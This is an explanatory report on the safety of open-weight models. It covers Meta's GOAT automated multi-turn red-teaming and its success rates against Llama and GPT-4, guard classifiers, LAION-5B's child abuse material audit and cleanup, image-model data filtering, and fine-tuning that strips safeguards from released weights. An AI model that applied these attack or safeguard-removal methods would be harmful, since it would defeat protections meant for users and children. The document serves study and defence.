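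A classifier with adjustable categories is still better than a stricter model for a business that wants to protect its customers. The danger is that a developer might relax the refusals in the weights, expecting the classifier to catch what gets through, and then publish the weights to people who don't use the classifier.

Google and OpenAI have released similar tools. Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, comes in three sizes, and the smallest has only 2 billion parameters, so it needs less computing power to run beside a small model. It covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, the deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text breaks it. A games company could ban cheating tips by adding a paragraph to its policy, whereas Llama Guard 3 has no such category. The reasoning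 takes time and computing power, so gpt-oss-safeguard suits a deployer who needs unusual rules more than one who needs to screen every message quickly.

### Llama 4: automated conversations and fewer refusals

Llama 3's testers found that long conversations generally produced more harmful output than single prompts. Testing conversations by hand is slow, so Meta built GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), which uses a language model to converse with the model under test and adapt to its replies. It is meant to imitate a persistent, moderately skilled user.

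*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of GOAT on 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark. GOAT had ten attempts at each goal, with up to five turns per conversation. It succeeded at least once on 97 percent of the goals against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an updated version of Llama 3, and on 88 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

Allowing ten attempts makes a big difference. If every conversation had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

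$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

A model that refuses most of the time can therefore still fail against someone who keeps trying, and nobody can ban a person who runs the weights on their own hardware.

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes using GOAT to cover known risks so that human experts could look for new ones. Meta fed data from its testing back into training, as it had done since Llama 2.

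Meta also reported in the announcement that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on contested political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It said the model now answered a question from one side of a debate but not the matching question from the other in less than 1 percent of cases. Meta presented the changes as a correction, saying that leading language models had historically leaned left.

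Critics saw the move as political. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quoted Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called it "a pretty blatant ideological play" aimed at the Trump administration. The refusal figures can't settle this dispute because they measure how often Llama 4 answers, not whether its answers are fair. A model can also avoid a subject without refusing. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested models from five developers, including Meta. It found that some were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

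Deployers can also partly control Llama 4's refusals through the system prompt. The model card, which NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces, suggests a prompt that tells the model never to lecture people and not to refuse political or social questions. Llama 2's default system prompt had made refusals more likely.

The card lists Meta's safety procedures but gives hardly any results. Meta says it worked to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, but the card includes no false refusal rate or violation rate, so readers can't tell whether the model became better at recognising harmless questions or just more willing to answer everything. Meta again evaluated whether the model could help attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but the card doesn't give the outcome, or even the basic test design that the Llama 3 paper had provided. The same is true of Meta's tests of automated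 cyberattacks.

For everyday uses such as chatbots, Meta ran its safety tests on Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3. This is sensible for a deployer who will use both, but the results would be weak evidence of how safe the weights are on their own. The card also describes no test in which Meta fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards, although outsiders had done that to Llama 2 within months of its release. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* describes Meta's successor to Llama Guard 3, from later in April, which has 12 billion parameters and screens images as well as text.

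### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta announced its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release the weights straight away. On the same day, it published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, which introduced an updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework for judging severe risks. According to *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*, a short commentary from CalcSnippets, the update expanded Meta's evaluations of chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI systems.

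Meta resumed open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, describes as small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics processor. Its Apache 2.0 licence places few restrictions on users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the reasoning that month in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues against restricting the most capable AI to a few institutions. His argument concerns who should hold powerful models and leaves open how to deal with a dangerous ability that testers find in one.

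In practice, Meta now decides model by model whether to release weights. On October 15, 2026, it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. It already had a newer version, 1.3, and in September *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to open it. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) attributes this to security and performance, citing Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work.

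Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open. Meta also evaluated the model under the framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and found that it met the thresholds for release. In the announcement, Meta doesn't describe the additional training or say whether it tested how much fine-tuning that training could withstand.

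Other people could start fine-tuning the model immediately. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published on release day, describes software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning tool, have also put a converted copy on Hugging Face, with instructions for running it locally, so Meta could no longer withdraw the model by removing its own files.

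## LAION-5B: child abuse material found in a public training set

Anyone could search LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, whereas outsiders could test Llama only by its answers because Meta published the weights but kept the training data private. In 2023 a researcher searched LAION-5B and found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By then many people had copies of the dataset and some had trained models on it, so its makers faced much the same problem as a developer who finds a flaw in weights already published.

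### Five billion links

LAION, a nonprofit based in Germany, assembled LAION-5B in 2022 from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. LAION (2023) counts more than 5.85 billion entries across its datasets. Each entry has the web address of an image rather than the image itself, along with a caption, the image's dimensions and a few predictions, including the probability that the image is unsafe to open at work. The captions come from alt text, which web pages include for people who can't see the picture. LAION used a machine-learning model to discard entries whose caption clearly didn't match the image, such as a picture of an ant captioned as a fruit.

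Developers who train on the dataset download this list, then fetch the images from their original addresses. Stability AI trained its Stable Diffusion models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. Google used a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, for its first Imagen research model, which it never released. LAION recommended LAION-5B for research and advised against building products on it.

LAION had tried to keep illegal images out by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to look for matches with a list of unwanted terms. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, criticised the list in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. One term was "underaged", a legal concept that such a model has barely learned and that people who post abuse images are unlikely to put in a caption. LAION's lead engineer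 had written in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything.

For over a year, nobody measured how much child abuse material remained in LAION-5B. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), US law makes it a crime to search for or possess such images, even for most researchers. Someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and the entry removed. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, then alerted Thiel after finding a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. Thiel began work in September 2023.

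### Searching without looking

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. Child protection organisations keep databases of hashes of abuse images that their analysts have identified. A researcher can check a new image's hash against those databases without seeing the new image or the known ones.

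Hashes come in two kinds. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies an exact file, and changing one pixel gives a completely different result. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture looks nearly the same. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a perceptual system from Microsoft. PhotoDNA has its own algorithm, but *MONET* (2026), a paper about another image dataset, explains a simpler one that illustrates the idea. The program turns the image grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and expresses it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest and records a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the others. The distance between two images with fingerprints $a$ and $b$ is the number of positions where they differ:

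$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} |a_i - b_i|$$

In *MONET*'s examples, images at a distance of 0, 2 or 4 are copies of one picture with different compression, resolution or colour. At larger distances, the program also matches some unrelated pictures with a similar layout. Whoever runs the search has to choose a cutoff, and a higher one catches more altered copies but produces more false matches.

Checking all 5.85 billion links with PhotoDNA would have taken 37 years at its default limit of about five queries a second. Thiel therefore began with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images, so they never reached Stanford's computers.

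Thiel then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff can legally view such images, and they confirmed or rejected each one. He used the confirmed images to look for others. Each image in LAION-5B already had an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to pictures with similar subjects, so Thiel could search for the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image. Checking the matches first mattered because a false match would have led him to unrelated images.

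MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that a first pass over one segment of the dataset produced 27 matches. A search of their neighbours found 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, or 4.5 percent. The 88 matches were copies of 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

Two other methods could detect some of the material that PhotoDNA missed. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, estimated how likely it was that images matching no database were abuse material, and C3P reviewed the images with the highest scores. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, gave Thiel access to its cryptographic hashes. LAION-5B's metadata already included exact hashes of its images, so he could check for matches even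 when an image's link no longer worked.

### 3,226 suspected, 1,008 confirmed

The search found 3,226 suspected items. Outside parties validated 1,008 of them, and the other 2,218 remained suspected. The confirmed items amount to about one in 5.8 million entries, but a developer who downloaded every image would still have had hundreds or more illegal pictures.

Thiel called the result a significant undercount and gave four reasons:

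- The hash databases are incomplete, since they contain only images that someone has found and reported.
- Many pictures had gone offline since LAION collected the links.
- He had no access to LAION's original set of reference images.
- LAION's classifier made mistakes, and an abuse image that it had rated as safe could escape a search that began with the unsafe ones.

About 30 percent of the links he checked were dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 percent higher than his count, and that his gut feeling was two to five times his count. The lower figure follows fairly directly from the dead links, but the higher one is a guess about images that no database contained.

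The count also gives little indication of how much the images changed the models. A model can learn about children from innocent photos and about sex from adult ones, then combine them. Thiel acknowledges this and claims only that the abuse images probably had some additional influence. Repeated images are a further concern, because a model is more likely to reproduce an image that appears many times in its training data, and so could reproduce the likeness of a real victim.

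### Why LAION couldn't just delete the links

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023 and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg, one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he hadn't contacted LAION beforehand. The complaint has merit, since security researchers normally warn the maintainer before they publish a flaw. With an earlier warning, LAION could have taken the official download offline sooner, though this would not have removed the copies that other people held.

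Deleting the bad entries and publishing the rest would have exposed the abuse images, because anyone with the old version could compare the two lists and see which entries were missing. Hosting sites also keep a public record of changes, which might reveal the deleted entries without a comparison. Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first hoped just to remove the images, but this problem convinced him that the datasets needed much larger changes, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children. His report advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or, as Fortune (2023) reported, to clean them with the help of intermediaries.

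### Re-LAION-5B

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had obtained hashes of known abuse images and links from C3P and from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down. Thiel supplied hashes from his own investigation. LAION compared these with hashes of the LAION-5B images from early 2023, which researchers had computed to stop anyone from swapping false images into the dataset. LAION's staff therefore didn't have to open any suspect links.

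| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. It also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had sent because the images, though legal, might expose children's private information.

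To avoid publishing a directory of abuse images, LAION hid these deletions among tens of millions of others. It published two versions, which differ in how much else they leave out:

- **Re-LAION-5B research** leaves out images that the classifier rated above 0.95 for unsafe content if their text also contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1 percent. LAION chose the threshold because the great majority of the known abuse images had scored above 0.99.
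- **Re-LAION-5B research-safe** uses a threshold of 0.45 to remove most sexual and other unsafe content as well. It leaves out about 176 million entries, or 3 percent.

A university laboratory that still has the original list and the images it downloaded in 2022 can compare its list with either new version, then delete the entries missing from the new one and their image files. It can do this without learning which entries were illegal. It loses a small share of its data and avoids downloading billions of images again. Someone who runs the same comparison to find abuse images gets about 65 million links, of which roughly one in 29,000 was a match, and many of those matching links no longer work.

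This is a clever way to repair a dataset that people have already copied, but like a corrected version of open weights, it works only for people who choose to use it. LAION has more control over new downloads, because researchers must state their affiliation and accept conditions on Hugging Face before downloading Re-LAION-5B.

### What the matching could miss

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of abuse images. This holds only for links known to its partners by July 2024, because checking against a list cannot detect an image that no analyst had catalogued.

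LAION also compared exact hashes, so it could miss a known image that someone had resized or saved again. Its own figures suggest that this happened, since C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, leaving at least 1,089 that only Thiel's list identified. Thiel had used perceptual matching, neighbour searches and a classifier to find images in this dataset. Some of his additional items may be suspected images that nobody confirmed. LAION advises other dataset makers to filter with hash lists from organisations like C3P and the IWF, but exact matching against those two organisations' lists alone would have missed nearly half of the links LAION removed.

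Dead links make the true number harder to establish. LAION subtracts Stanford's 1,008 live links from its total and concludes that the other 1,228 are very likely dead. This assumes that Stanford had confirmed every link that still worked, which Thiel never claimed. A dead link also prevents only new downloads. Developers who downloaded the images in 2022 may still have them and may have trained models on them.

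A classifier can flag abuse images that aren't in any database, as Thorn's did for Thiel. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier, with guidance on using it within a wider child safety system. Classifiers make mistakes, so someone legally authorized to view the images still has to check the results.

Thiel's more drastic suggestion, removing every picture of a child, would also miss many at this scale. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested automatic methods of finding children in image datasets, and none found more than 93.9 percent of them in any dataset. At that rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in a dataset the size of LAION-5B's English-language portion. The method chosen for a smaller dataset discarded 27.2 percent of its images, although only about 7 percent showed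 children, so most of the discarded images did not show children.

Whether such partial cleaning is enough depends on how many examples a model needs to learn from. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists this as an open problem. Researchers can't settle it by generating abuse images to test a model, because that is illegal.

Cleaning the dataset also did not change models already trained on it. Kale and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the gold standard, but prohibitively expensive. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised LAION's improvements and called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn next. The company Runway had removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the day before Re-LAION-5B came out.

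### Open and closed datasets

LAION argues that an open dataset is safer because anyone can inspect it, report problems and check the fixes. The Stanford investigation supports this, since Thiel needed the links, unsafe scores, embeddings and image hashes, which were all public. He told Hendrix that the audit was possible only because the data was open. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and argued that closed datasets should be open to similar audits. He said newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safety measures, but some of the developers' changes had also made the training data less transparent.

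But making a dataset public doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available for download since June 2019, but the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) didn't examine it until 2025. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher rate than Stanford found in LAION-5B, although NudeNet consisted mostly of explicit images. C3P didn't search for abuse images that were new to it, so this too may be an undercount.

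The site that hosted NudeNet stopped offering the identified images after C3P sent a removal notice. By then, C3P had found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model.

Some companies with closed datasets now search them before training. In 2025, Amazon reported finding hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data from outside sources, mostly by scanning material collected for its AI models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) says that Amazon removed them before training. Removing images at that stage is better than removing them after release, as LAION had to, because there are no outside copies or finished models to fix.

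But the reports were of little use to anyone outside Amazon. They didn't include where the images came from, so NCMEC couldn't trace them or have them taken down. Amazon said it didn't have that information. Amazon also deliberately set a loose cutoff for matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so the number of reports isn't a count of abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the public misread the reports for about six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them in the first half of 2025 under the heading "Generative AI", and journalists and politicians thought AI had made the images, though Amazon said it had made none of them.

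Outsiders could argue over the total for LAION-5B because they had the links and LAION's account of the matching. For closed datasets, they have only what each company chooses to disclose. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found suspected abuse images, which they reported. Meta wouldn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, which could mean that the data contained none or that its scans missed them.

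## Stable Diffusion and FLUX: keeping abuse imagery out of open image models

Stable Diffusion, the best-known model trained on LAION-5B, generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI released its weights in August 2022, and the model was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The first releases, versions 1.1 to 1.5, relied on a separate classifier called the safety checker, which replaced any finished picture it classified as sexual with a black image. The checker did not change what the model generated, and because it ran on the user's own computer, the user could switch it off.

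Some deployers wanted the checker but couldn't find it. When version 2.0 came out in November 2022, the owner of a Twitter bot that produced Stable Diffusion images asked in a forum thread called *Stable Diffusion v2* how to add it, since it seemed to be off by default and they had found no instructions. Someone replied that they had thought the new model was inherently safe for work "for legal reasons", and that changing this would require fine-tuning on new data.

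### Why removing known abuse images is not enough

An image model of this kind is trained to estimate the random noise that a program has added to a captioned picture, so that the program can subtract it. A second model, the text encoder, turns the caption into numbers that guide the estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, following the user's description.

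An image model trained on enough captioned pictures can draw an astronaut riding a horse even if no training picture showed one, because the data included many pictures of each. Much of an image model's usefulness comes from this ability to combine concepts. The same ability means that a model can produce abuse imagery without having trained on any, if its data included both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children.

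Removing known abuse images, as LAION did, helps protect the victims in them, but a model trained on both adult content and images of children can still combine the two to produce new abuse imagery. To prevent this, a developer also has to leave out one or the other. Automatic methods miss some images of children, and a model trained without children can't illustrate a birthday party or a school textbook. Leaving out adult content also removes some art and medical imagery, which most users would miss less.

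### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

To keep adult content out of its training data, Stability AI excluded every picture that LAION's classifier rated above 0.1 for unsafe content. The model card on Microsoft Azure describes this cutoff as conservative. It would exclude, for example, a beach photograph that the classifier rated 80 percent likely to be harmless.

Many users hated the result. One argued in Creative Bloq that the new model couldn't be as good as its predecessors because "it can’t create something it has never seen before". That is roughly true of a subject missing entirely from the training data, which is why the filter could work, but models can combine familiar subjects in ways they haven't seen.

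It is hard to tell how much the filter reduced image quality, because Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time. Users also found it harder to get pictures of celebrities or imitations of particular artists. According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed those losses to how the software encoded and retrieved data, and only the loss of adult content to filtering. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* attributed more of the losses to the training data, and listed celebrity pictures among the material Stability AI had removed.

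The Decoder reported two replies from Mostaque to critics of the filtering. He said none of them could explain why it would make sense to publish a model trained on both adult content and images of children. This is a good argument whether or not the dataset contained any abuse images. He also said that people who wanted adult content could fine-tune the model to produce it. That may have reassured artists who draw nudes, but he was also conceding that the filter wouldn't stop anyone willing to retrain the weights.

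Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks after version 2.0. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes. The company explained that the old filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the dataset, which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. The developers trained version 2.0 further, mostly with the filter's cutoff raised from 0.1 to 0.98.

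At a cutoff of 0.98, the filter removed only pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. That probably still excluded most of the abuse images that researchers later identified in LAION-5B, since the great majority scored above 0.99. But it readmitted every picture that scored between the two cutoffs. Some adult content scored in the same range as harmless pictures of people, so Stability AI couldn't recover all of the harmless pictures without readmitting some adult content.

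### What became of version 1.5

The filtered models didn't replace the older ones. Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, released version 1.5 in October 2022, a month before version 2.0. Many people who disliked version 2.0 kept building on version 1.5. Thiel's Stanford report of December 2023 described version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery and recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it wherever feasible, unless someone had added safety measures to them.

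Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face eight months later. According to ABC News, the company explained that it had planned to retire research models it no longer maintained.

The removal broke software that downloaded the file from Runway's page, which mostly affected people with no bad intentions. It didn't affect copies already on people's computers or the many models others had fine-tuned from version 1.5. Users soon uploaded the original again, including to Hugging Face.

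The earlier, unfiltered release also limits what version 2.0's filter could achieve. However strict the filter, people who want an unfiltered model will keep using the old one until the new one is so much better that the old one no longer appeals. Image models were improving quickly in these years, so filtering later releases could still matter a good deal.

### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with the social effects of technology, published a set of commitments called Safety by Design. Ten companies signed up at the start, including Stability AI, Meta, Mistral AI and Civitai, a site where people share image models.

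The signatories agreed to look for abuse material in their training data, remove it and report it. They also agreed to address the risk of training a model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. In practice, this means leaving one or the other out of the model's training data, because sorting them into separate datasets doesn't reduce the risk if the same model is trained on both.

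Under the commitments, a signatory also agrees that, before hosting its model, it will assess the model's potential to produce abuse imagery, for example by red-teaming or releasing it in phases, and put safeguards in place. It should also try to publish a child safety section with the model, explaining what it did to prevent misuse. For open weights, the developer has to complete these steps before the first download.

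Companies that host other people's models agreed to prohibit models that generate abuse material and to keep them off their sites. The original developer can't do this alone, because anyone can retrain a filtered model and upload the result.

All of this is voluntary, and much depends on how a company interprets "addressing" a risk. Stability AI's cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.98 both kept some adult content away from pictures of children, but the difference was large enough that users noticed it immediately.

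### FLUX: fixes in the data and in the weights

Researchers who had helped create Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs in 2024. The company's open image models, called FLUX, combine data filtering with fine-tuning that is roughly equivalent to refusal training for text models. In March 2025 the company became a member of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which gave it access to the charity's detection tools, according to the IWF's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025).

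Three months later Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext dev, which edits pictures according to written instructions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes it as a 12-billion-parameter model that can run on consumer hardware. Editing makes the problem worse, because a user can start from a photograph of a real person. The company therefore had to consider nonconsensual sexual images of adults as well as CSAM.

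According to the model card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* reproduces, Black Forest Labs filtered several kinds of sexual content out of the pretraining data. It then removed known CSAM from the post-training data with the IWF's help and fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts and behaviours.

During this work, outside testers tried to get illegal content from 21 checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some were from the dev model and others from a hosted version called pro. They then evaluated the final versions. The card reports "very high resilience" and a better result than similar open models, but gives no rates.

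Black Forest Labs did more for FLUX.2 dev, a 32-billion-parameter model released on 25 November 2025. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company also filtered known CSAM out of the pretraining data. The final evaluation used about 2,800 prompts and included other open models. The company's code page, *FLUX.2* (2025), gives 15 January 2026 as the release date of the four smaller FLUX.2 klein models, which have between 4 and 9 billion parameters.

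Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports test results for all five FLUX.2 releases, based on about 3,800 prompts. An outside firm, Cinder, ran the tests, and human labellers judged the images. Safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints. The finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open image models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

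The range of 77 to 98 percent is wide. If 100 of the test prompts had worked before the fine-tuning, 23 would still work after a 77 percent reduction, but only 2 after a 98 percent reduction. Black Forest Labs plots each model's results relative to the worst one tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, and doesn't publish the underlying rates. The comparison helps readers judge marginal risk, as the company intended, but it is much less useful for judging absolute risk, since a tenth of a very high rate could still be high. The post also doesn't report how often the fine-tuning spoiled harmless requests, so we can't compare that side effect with the false refusal rates that Meta measured for Llama.

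The klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities of the five. This is reassuring because Black Forest Labs expects them to be the ones people run most on their own computers, and the two smallest have an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require anyone to use a filter.

The dev models' licence requires a filter or human review, and the company may check known deployers at random. It reports that ordinary moderation could eliminate nearly all remaining vulnerabilities. But the filter for FLUX.1 Kontext dev is separate code that the deployer has to add, much like Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, and someone generating illegal images at home is unlikely to add it or to be a known deployer. People must also accept the company's conditions before downloading the dev models from its Hugging Face pages. Unsloth has republished both models with the same weights and licence so that people can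 skip that step.

Cinder's evaluation couldn't directly measure whether fine-tuning would undo the safeguards. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this, but expects that circumventing them will take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. This is plausible for adult content the model never saw, because someone has to supply the missing images. It is less plausible for concepts the model learned and the company later suppressed. Llama 2's refusals also came from fine-tuning, and researchers removed them for less than $200.

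### Testing for material that is illegal to make

A red-teamer who gets a model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime, because the output itself is illegal. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that criminal liability for creating and possessing the material prevents developers from testing their models. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, was a little less categorical in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). He wrote that companies are either legally blocked from testing or face significant legal risk, so they can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

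Black Forest Labs reported results for potential CSAM, which Cinder's labellers identified using criteria consistent with legal definitions. The company doesn't explain what arrangements kept this work lawful, so other developers can't easily copy the method.

Developers usually test for legal content instead and infer the rest. They can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both can probably combine them, so these tests give evidence of the risk without anyone making an illegal image.

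Researchers can also study a harmless combination in place of abuse imagery. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* used a child wearing glasses. The researchers used automatic filters to remove as many pictures of children as they could from the training data, trained a model on the rest and tried to make it draw a child in glasses. This took only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model, because the filters had missed some children. Even with perfect filtering, someone with the weights could restore the concept by fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

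"None" may be slightly too strong in practice, since fine-tuning takes some skill and many people won't bother, but it fairly describes how much the filter does to stop someone who has decided to remove it. The experiment filtered out children, whereas Stability AI and Black Forest Labs filtered out adult content, so restoring the missing concept could take a different amount of effort.

A substitute like this is useful for studying how models combine concepts, but it is a poor check on a particular fix. Black Forest Labs trained its models to suppress specific concepts, presumably not including glasses. A model could therefore draw a child in glasses and still resist requests for abuse imagery, or the suppression could fail in a way that no legal test would reveal.

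On 12 November 2025, the UK government proposed broadening a power already in its Crime and Policing Bill to authorise testing of AI models for CSAM. The broader power would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. AI developers and charities like the IWF could become authorised testers, with a legal defence for offences they would otherwise commit during the tests. A group of experts would help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing.

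Parliament passed the measure as section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. But the section only allows the Secretary of State to create the defence through regulations, and there was no sign of any regulations by early December. Until they exist, testers have no defence under section 111. A UK authorisation also wouldn't settle the legal position of testers in other countries, where many developers of open image models are based.

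In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the scheme but points out that companies have no legal duty to test their systems before deployment or to share the results. A developer could still release an image model without finding out what it can do.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator intended for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, though this part was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. That is a reasonable line to draw for open weights, because the developer loses control of the model at release and the person who retrains it for abuse chooses to do so. But it leaves the original developer with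 little legal reason to make that retraining difficult.

### What the abuse figures show about open models

The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while the number of still images fell by about a third.

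Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in the whole of 2025. AI-generated material accounted for only 491 of the 311,610 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025, although a single report can cover many images.

The IWF thinks open models may have contributed to the rise in video. Several open video models came out in 2025, and its analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. But the charity doesn't record this systematically. Its totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so the number of videos it found could have grown faster or more slowly than the number offenders made.

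More direct evidence shows that offenders modify open models. The government's factsheet describes offenders training off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, then selling the models. The IWF found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 victims. Retraining a model and passing it on normally requires its weights, so these cases almost certainly began with open releases.

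Neither the totals nor the cases show which model releases offenders used, which is the information a developer would need most. If most of the modified models descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5, that would support stricter filtering before release. If they descend from filtered models, that would suggest that offenders can restore the missing content fairly easily. Offenders also use ready-made "nudifying" apps and companion chatbots, and the IWF's published figures don't separate images made with these tools from images made with downloaded models.

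## Tamper-resistant training: making a safeguard hard to train away

The refusals in Llama 2 and the suppressed concepts in FLUX both came from fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning can remove them. Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tests one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), on two safeguards, refusal training and unlearning. Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, in this case knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

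### Simulating the attacker

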